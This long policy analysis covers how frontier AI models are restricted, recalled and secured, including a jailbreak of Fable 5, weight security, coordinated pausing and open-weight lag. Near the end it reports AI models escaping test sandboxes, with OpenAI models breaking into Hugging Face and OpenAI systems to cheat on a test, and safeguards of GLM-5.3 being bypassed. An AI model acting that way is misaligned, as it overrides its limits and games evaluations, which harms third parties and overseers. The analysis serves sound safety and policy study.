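Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American and British government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

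Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in a way its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

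Accounts of the next day conflict. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites officials who say they spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company had to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties. The letter didn't say why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

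Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

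### How much the bypass gave away

During the suspension, Anthropic found that weaker models such as GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, even the smallest, could also write the report's single exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Success on easy flaws doesn't show whether the technique would have got Fable 5 to find the hard ones that only a Mythos-class model can. Anthropic says that it wouldn't have, because the technique worked only on requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. An outsider could settle this by trying the technique on harder targets and publishing the result. The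 federal testing centre, CAISI, came closest to doing this when it tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. By Anthropic's account, it found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's retrained classifier now blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms. Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, had argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed, because defenders make the same requests every day, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that trying to block it would make the model less useful to defenders.

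### The case for the order, and against it

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on 13 June. He said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then "reluctantly" imposed the export control (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

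A reasonable argument supports this. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable 5 is such a model with safeguards added. An official who hears that the safeguards have failed therefore has reason to assume that the model is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and concluded that users could get past the safeguards. Wrongly withdrawing a model is also a less serious mistake than wrongly leaving it available, because a company can restore a model within hours but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid.

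Officials were also worried about who had access to the restricted Mythos model. In April, unauthorised people had reached it using information from a data breach. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access too, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. According to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos access to organisations that the government hadn't approved.

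Anthropic's main objection was that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks. If one were enough to justify a recall, it argued, no company could release anything. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals argued that the order took the best tools from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was.

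The order also applied far beyond hostile countries. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called it badly thought out because it barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research on the models (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

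The government was concerned with what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and an official told Axios that other models weren't a threat because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic was concerned with what the jailbreak had released, which those other models could also produce. Both concerns matter. A narrow jailbreak of a model with a very dangerous capability is a reason to investigate urgently and restrict the affected requests in the meantime, but it isn't obviously a reason to stop people from using the model to write a report or translate a contract.

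Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have taken the milder step of sending all security-related requests there for a few days while CAISI checked the finding. That would have hurt defenders, though less than losing the model altogether. Asking for a short pause was defensible given what officials knew on 12 June. Keeping the controls for 18 days is much harder to defend, because anyone with the report and access to GPT-5.5 could have checked Anthropic's central claim within that time.

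### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence, effective at once. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this legal basis plausible but unsettled, depending on what the government thinks Anthropic was exporting:

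- **The weights** are the clearest case of technology, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous answers** might count if they contain the information needed to build a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model** hasn't traditionally counted, because export rules haven't covered foreigners' use of online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to change that.

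Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The second theory doesn't fit the letter well, because the letter named the models, not particular answers. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet it restricted all foreigners. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because it allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

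Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied with the order in less than five hours. It disagreed with the order but couldn't risk criminal penalties while a court considered the question. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards.

### What makes a recall difficult

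The order was in theory a restriction on certain users, which is among the milder options for correcting a released model. It became a total shutdown because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. A user's location wouldn't have been enough, since the order covered a French engineer in Boston as much as one in Paris. Asking all users for passports in case this happens again would be a serious intrusion on privacy for the sake of a rare event. The partial approval of 26 June was more practical because it applied to named organisations, which a developer can identify because it has contracts with them.

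The withdrawal hurt customers whether or not their work involved cybersecurity. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, a medical researcher describes abandoning a planned evaluation of Fable and going back to Opus 4.8, and a founder worries that American competitors will get the model back first.

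Legion's description seems exaggerated for a product that had been on sale for less than four days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers lost an advantage rather than their whole service. A recall would do much more damage a year after launch, when hospitals or banks might have built systems around the model and retired their old ones. A developer that suspects a problem therefore has a reason to act early, while customers can still easily switch back. It should also keep the previous model running for some time after each launch.

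The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed beforehand on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic said afterwards that developers had no shared standard for deciding which findings were urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. The severity scale it drafted in response helps grade jailbreaks, but no level automatically requires a recall. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that more of these disputes can take place before customers are involved.

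### Keeping a model from the public

A company avoids most of these problems by not releasing the model. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it feared people would misuse the model, which had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so the public couldn't attack its safeguards and no startup had built a product on it.

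The decision held for about two months. Anthropic then released Fable 5, after doubling the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before launch. Holding back a model can therefore allow time for better safeguards as well as for patching, but it doesn't give a developer much practice against real attackers. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days of the public release. In thousands of hours of earlier testing, testers had either missed it or judged such findings too minor to matter.

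A developer can go further than Anthropic did in April and keep a model entirely for its own staff. That doesn't by itself make the model safe, and how much it helps depends on the danger:

- **Misuse by strangers.** Internal use removes nearly all of this risk for as long as the weights stay secure. Criminals can't jailbreak a model that they can't reach.
- **Misuse by insiders.** The risk remains, and it may become worse. A few employees would have abilities that nobody outside could match or even knew about.
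- **Loss of control.** Internal use may offer very little protection. A model that helps with a company's own research may work with its code, its computers and the safeguards of the next model, so it could do more damage there than in a customer's chat window.
- **Lack of preparation.** Outsiders can't test the model or see how quickly abilities are advancing, and software makers may not realise how little time they have. California's confidential reports on internal use fill only part of this gap.

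A company that withholds a model from the public may also use it to build a stronger one, which widens the gap between the models that exist and those the public knows about. Using the model internally while helping defenders is a sensible policy if the concern is that criminals will exploit hospitals' software. But if the concern is that the model won't obey its developer, the company has to restrict what the model can do internally, or stop training more capable versions until it can control them.

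### When companies have promised to stop

Most leading developers have published policies that say when they will withdraw a model or hold back its release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compared twelve of these policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set both. The policies work in roughly the same way. A company defines a level of dangerous capability, tests its models against it, and promises not to continue with a model that reaches it until the matching protections are ready.

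OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets separate requirements for releasing and developing a model. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Models that create a new kind of threat are rated "Critical" and need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The same revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

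Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In the 2025 text, it also recommends some protections for the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

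Anthropic has loosened its promise the most. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training if it couldn't adequately secure a dangerous model, and to replacing a deployed model with a weaker one if temporary protections failed. Version 3, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It argued that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

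That argument is strongest when a rival is about to reach the same capability anyway. It is weak when one company is clearly ahead, because that company's pause would delay the danger, and version 3 at least retains the promise to pause in that case. But each company decides for itself whether it is ahead. In a close race, each of three companies can honestly say that it isn't the leader, or that the others haven't stopped, so none of them pauses. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it can't hold them to a promise they have already removed.

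### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way out of this in 2023. Their scheme differs from the general moratoriums that some people called for that year because it starts only when a test finds something sufficiently dangerous. It has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers, or outside auditors, evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Pause alone.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. It also restricts similar models that are already on the market and stops publishing research that would help others reproduce the capability.
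3. **Pause together.** The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The original developer contains the model, perhaps by cutting its computers off from outside networks, and tightens security against theft. It then studies why the model failed and adds protections, while the other developers take corresponding steps where appropriate.
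5. **Resume.** Work restarts when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous is dangerous enough and which models count as similar. A threshold that is too low would stop the industry over trivial findings, and one that is too high would miss the cases that matter. They describe four ways to run the scheme:

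| Version | Who tells the other developers | What makes them comply | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody in particular; the results are public | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The developer whose model failed | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Monitoring by the auditor, which has access to the models | The auditor |
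| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigations and fines | The regulator |

They consider the shared auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would work well and what companies might accept. A voluntary pause is easiest to arrange, but a single company that refuses could cause severe harm. Under a contract, a rich company could pay the penalty and continue. The auditor version has a weakness when several auditors are involved, because a developer that has fallen behind may want to trigger a pause to catch up.

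Competition law is a serious obstacle to the contract version. American and European law generally forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce or sell, and a joint pause is such an agreement, whatever the motive. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could instead sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, though they say they aren't competition lawyers. This may not be enough, because American courts can treat separate contracts with the same intermediary as a single agreement if each company signs on the understanding that its competitors will too, and a pausing scheme depends on that understanding. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the problem, as would a limited exemption like those some other industries have received.

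No group of developers appears to have paused in this way, though some of what a joint pause would need exists. Companies run the tests, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about capabilities of concern, but that agreement doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Anthropic's decision in April paused only its own release, and the company continued developing models. In June the government stopped Anthropic's models while competitors kept selling theirs, including the ones that had reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Later that month OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but this applied only to OpenAI's own model.

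Even a pause by every American developer would not cover companies abroad. Three days into the ban on Fable 5, Stan pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. The scheme also can't restrict a model after its developer has published the weights, which is why Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep the weights of their most advanced models private.

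## Securing model weights, and the case of weights already public

All the restrictions covered so far depend on the model running on computers that its developer controls. A classifier can check a request because the request passes through the developer's servers, and a recall works because the developer can switch the model off there. Someone who copies the weights escapes both, along with usage records and account bans. The think tank RAND describes such a thief as having a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every user within hours, but it couldn't have withdrawn a stolen copy. A developer might not notice a theft, since the original weights stay where they were, and it would then keep planning as if attackers were months behind.

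### RAND's five security levels

The standard work on preventing such theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 routes to the weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Nevo and colleagues estimated which attackers could use each route, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a company at each level should be able to stop.

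| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
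| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The last step, reaching the top security level (SL5), is the hardest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn that level into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

Companies say little publicly about which level they have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by FAR.AI, could offer only a personal estimate. The clearest statement came from Anthropic in May 2025, when it adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most company insiders. The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or insiders with sophisticated means, so it falls short of SL4 and probably a little short of SL3.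 Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that help seriously with cyberattacks and higher levels for those that could automate AI research. SL2 seems low for a model like Mythos, since the attackers who most want one include states.

One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold its model weights, which are large enough that the limit makes them slow to copy. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Copying a file of that size over a connection capped at one megabit per second would take 144 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. The cap can't protect the know-how behind a model, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a training method in a short conversation or pick it up from a screen. A rival who learns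 the method still has to train a model, but may need much less time to do it.

### Unauthorised users of Mythos

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, when the group was still using the model regularly. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they gained access through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

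The group apparently did no harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a source's claim that the group didn't use Mythos for cybersecurity. The source's screenshots and live demonstration prove that the group had access, but they don't show how it used the model. If merely curious outsiders can gain access, a foreign intelligence service presumably can too, and the White House later suspected that a China-linked group had.

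Still, this was a much smaller failure than a theft of weights, because the group could use the model only while the connection lasted. The weak point was a supplier, so a developer that vets its partners also has to check who else can access those partners' systems.

### Models that left their test environments

Developers test cyber abilities by having a model attack targets inside an isolated network, often with its safeguards reduced to see everything it can do. In July 2026, that isolation failed at OpenAI more than once. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a pre-release model after it got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

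OpenAI disclosed a more serious case the next day, 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) recounts that the company's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading product.

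The known damage grew over the following days. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically written incident summary, records that nobody lost customer data. But ten days after the disclosure, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first thought, including customers of other AI infrastructure services. Early assurances about the damage in a case like this are provisional, and developers should say so when they give them.

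OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. OpenAI (2026) also said that it had never meant to release the model and was working with the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of what the models did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs.

A smaller case followed in Britain. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 reached the internet from a security test through a configuration mistake, without doing any direct harm. Careful setup would have prevented that escape, but not the one at OpenAI, where the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

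These escapes matter for weight security because RAND's levels rank human attackers, who mostly start outside the company, while a model under test starts inside. OpenAI's models were trying to get a better score, but a model that can compromise research infrastructure for that purpose might reach stored weights the same way. Developers still need the tests to find dangerous capabilities, but they can run them on machines with no route to valuable weights and assume that the model will try to get out.

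### When the developer publishes the weights itself

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out the advantages of this. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach.

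Once a copy of the weights has been downloaded or stolen, the developer can never filter or monitor its use, or recall it. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to defeat. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also altered the weights to weaken its refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model still did most of its normal work.

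Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and keeps its own weights private. However, Irregular's tests of the same model also support their finding. The model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

A developer has to address a dangerous capability in an open-weight model before publishing the weights. It can keep the model from learning the dangerous material, and it can find out what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

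### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information, but the information stays in the weights, and an attacker can recover it with a little retraining. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it from scratch.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). (This isn't the O'Brien of the 2024 proposal.) They worked on biological threats:

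1. They searched the training data for documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology.
2. A small classifier read the documents that the search had flagged and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training needed.
3. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without.
4. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on biothreat texts, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

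Before the retraining attack, the filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted the retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after training.

Filtering has important limits. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of specialist text for an amateur to collect, but it is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and a state laboratory could find it. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from reading and reasoning about dangerous information in a paper the user pastes in or in search results. The models were small by 2026 standards, too, and a larger one may be better at working out what the filter removed.

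Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much dangerous biology consists of particular facts and procedures, found in documents that a filter can detect. But skill at exploiting software overlaps heavily with skill at writing it. Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without being trained specifically for that, so a developer would have to remove a great deal of ordinary programming material from the training data to prevent it.

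### Attacking the model before release

A developer can test its safeguards by trying to make its own model dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The researchers removed the refusals, then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in an environment where it could write and run code.

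Even after this, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" capability level in OpenAI's policy. It was only slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI decided to publish partly because of these results.

This is the right test for an open release because it measures the model that attackers could end up with, rather than the version OpenAI ships with its refusals intact, and because OpenAI has more computing power and expertise than nearly any criminal group. But the result holds only for the methods available at the time. If someone discovers a better way to train or equip the model a year later, OpenAI can repeat the test but can't take the weights back, so the model needs to pass by a comfortable margin.

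Outsiders can test a model themselves if the developer hosts it for a while before releasing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of other open-weight models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, The Decoder reports. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Eleven days is very little time to act on such a finding, and nobody could make Moonshot wait. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models.

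### What Moonshot's filter bought

Moonshot did more with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. It had noticed that hacking material and vulnerability-finding tasks had got into two later stages of training, one in which the model reads additional text after the main training data and one in which it learns by trial and error. The company removed this material from both stages but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

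The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version trained without the filtering scored 90.5%. The released model therefore failed twice as often, at a rate of 19% compared with 9.5%.

The filter doubled the number of failures, but the number of solved problems would fall only from 181 to 162, or by about a tenth. Moonshot says that the released model still outperformed its predecessor, so an attacker who switches from the old model to the new one gains ability despite the filter. The loss may matter more than a tenth suggests, since the last problems on a test are usually the hardest, and those may be the ones the filtered model can no longer solve.

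Attackers can also make up some of the difference by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model succeeds in a single attempt. But as with repeated jailbreak attempts, the tries aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller.

Both scores come from models that nobody has tampered with, so they don't show how quickly someone could restore the capability Moonshot removed, which matters more. The 2025 biology experiment filtered all the training data from the start, whereas Moonshot describes filtering only the later stages, by which point a model may already have learned much of the subject. A retraining attack like OpenAI's would show whether someone could erase the 9.5-point difference in a weekend or would need months.

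Even so, the filter seems worth having, because it left the model strong at general programming and makes careless or unskilled attackers work harder. Moonshot concedes that K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws but says it does so less well than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026). Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier has the same weakness as grading jailbreaks against existing tools, because the baseline keeps rising in both cases.

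### How long defenders have

Securing model weights holds back a capability only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that matches it. Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index of ability. Epoch AI compares models on its own general index. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compares the length of task that open and closed models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. AISI tested cyber abilities specifically, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

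| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

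Raschka also gives a gap of 93 days for K3.1 Pro, measured on 3 December instead of 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The 64-day gap at release matters more for defenders, because that is how long it took for the abilities of Claude Fable 5.1 to become available to everyone. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

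Open models have trailed further in cyber ability than in general ability, which helps defenders, but the cyber gap may be shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* gives a reason to think the general figures are too short, since open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, whose questions may have been in the training data.

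Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, can be compared with these averages. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. On a test of building exploits for part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. The lead on that skill therefore lasted about four months. It was longer on other skills, since the attack scenarios GLM-5.3 completed resemble what Irregular first saw from a December 2025 closed model.

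A reasonable central guess for the gap in cyber capabilities is therefore four months, or about 17 weeks, though anything from two to seven months is plausible. In the earlier illustration, where a tenth of all machines install a patch each week, installation alone takes ten weeks, which leaves seven for finding the flaw, writing the patch and testing it. If the gap is only two months, attackers get the capability before the last machines are patched, even if the patch is ready on the first day.

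The true figure could be longer or shorter for several reasons. These measurements mostly start from a closed model's release, but its developer may have known about the capability for months by then. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them. Running the best open models is also expensive. Kimi K3 needs at least eight top-end chips, and Mozilla found that models small enough for one ordinary server score considerably lower. The expense keeps out some amateurs, but others can rent a hosted copy. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

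Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model if another company sells a comparable closed one with weak safeguards. AISI saw a similar jump in cyber ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Mythos Preview. From then on, Anthropic's lead time depended partly on how well OpenAI guarded its own model. None of these figures apply to biology, which AISI's tests didn't cover and where defences can take years to build.

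## Giving defenders access first

Even if attackers will have a capability within about four months no matter what its developer does, the developer can decide who uses it until then. It can give the model to the people who repair software and protect networks, and refuse it to everyone else. Companies call this trusted access.

### The argument, and when it fails

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, trace the idea to a report they published in May 2025 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the 2024 proposal. They coined the term "differential access" in that report for shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities to give defenders the greatest possible advantage over attackers. Under this approach, developers would promote low-risk tools to everyone, vet the users of riskier ones, and by default deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. Even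 for the most dangerous tools, the report advised against shutting defenders out completely, because a hostile state might build or steal the same capability and find them unprepared.

The report also proposed small coalitions of AI developers and "keystone defenders", whose software many others depend on. It named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. Eleven months later, all three were partners in Anthropic's programme.

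Toner reached a similar conclusion from her idea of an adaptation buffer. She says the buffer begins once people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any company sells the model. Much of the useful work in that time, such as training the operators of power and water systems or planning how to recover from a large attack, doesn't require AI. Early access is therefore only one way to use the time.

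The timing of access matters a great deal. In the 17-week example above, a software maker that gets the model in the first week has just enough time to ship a patch and for its customers to install it. If it gets the model ten weeks later and still needs seven weeks to produce the patch, it ships the patch as attackers arrive, before any customers have installed it.

The argument fails, or loses much of its force, under several conditions:

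- **Attackers already have the capability.** CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either has such models already or will have them in slightly under a year. Against an agency that has one, early access only lets defenders catch up.
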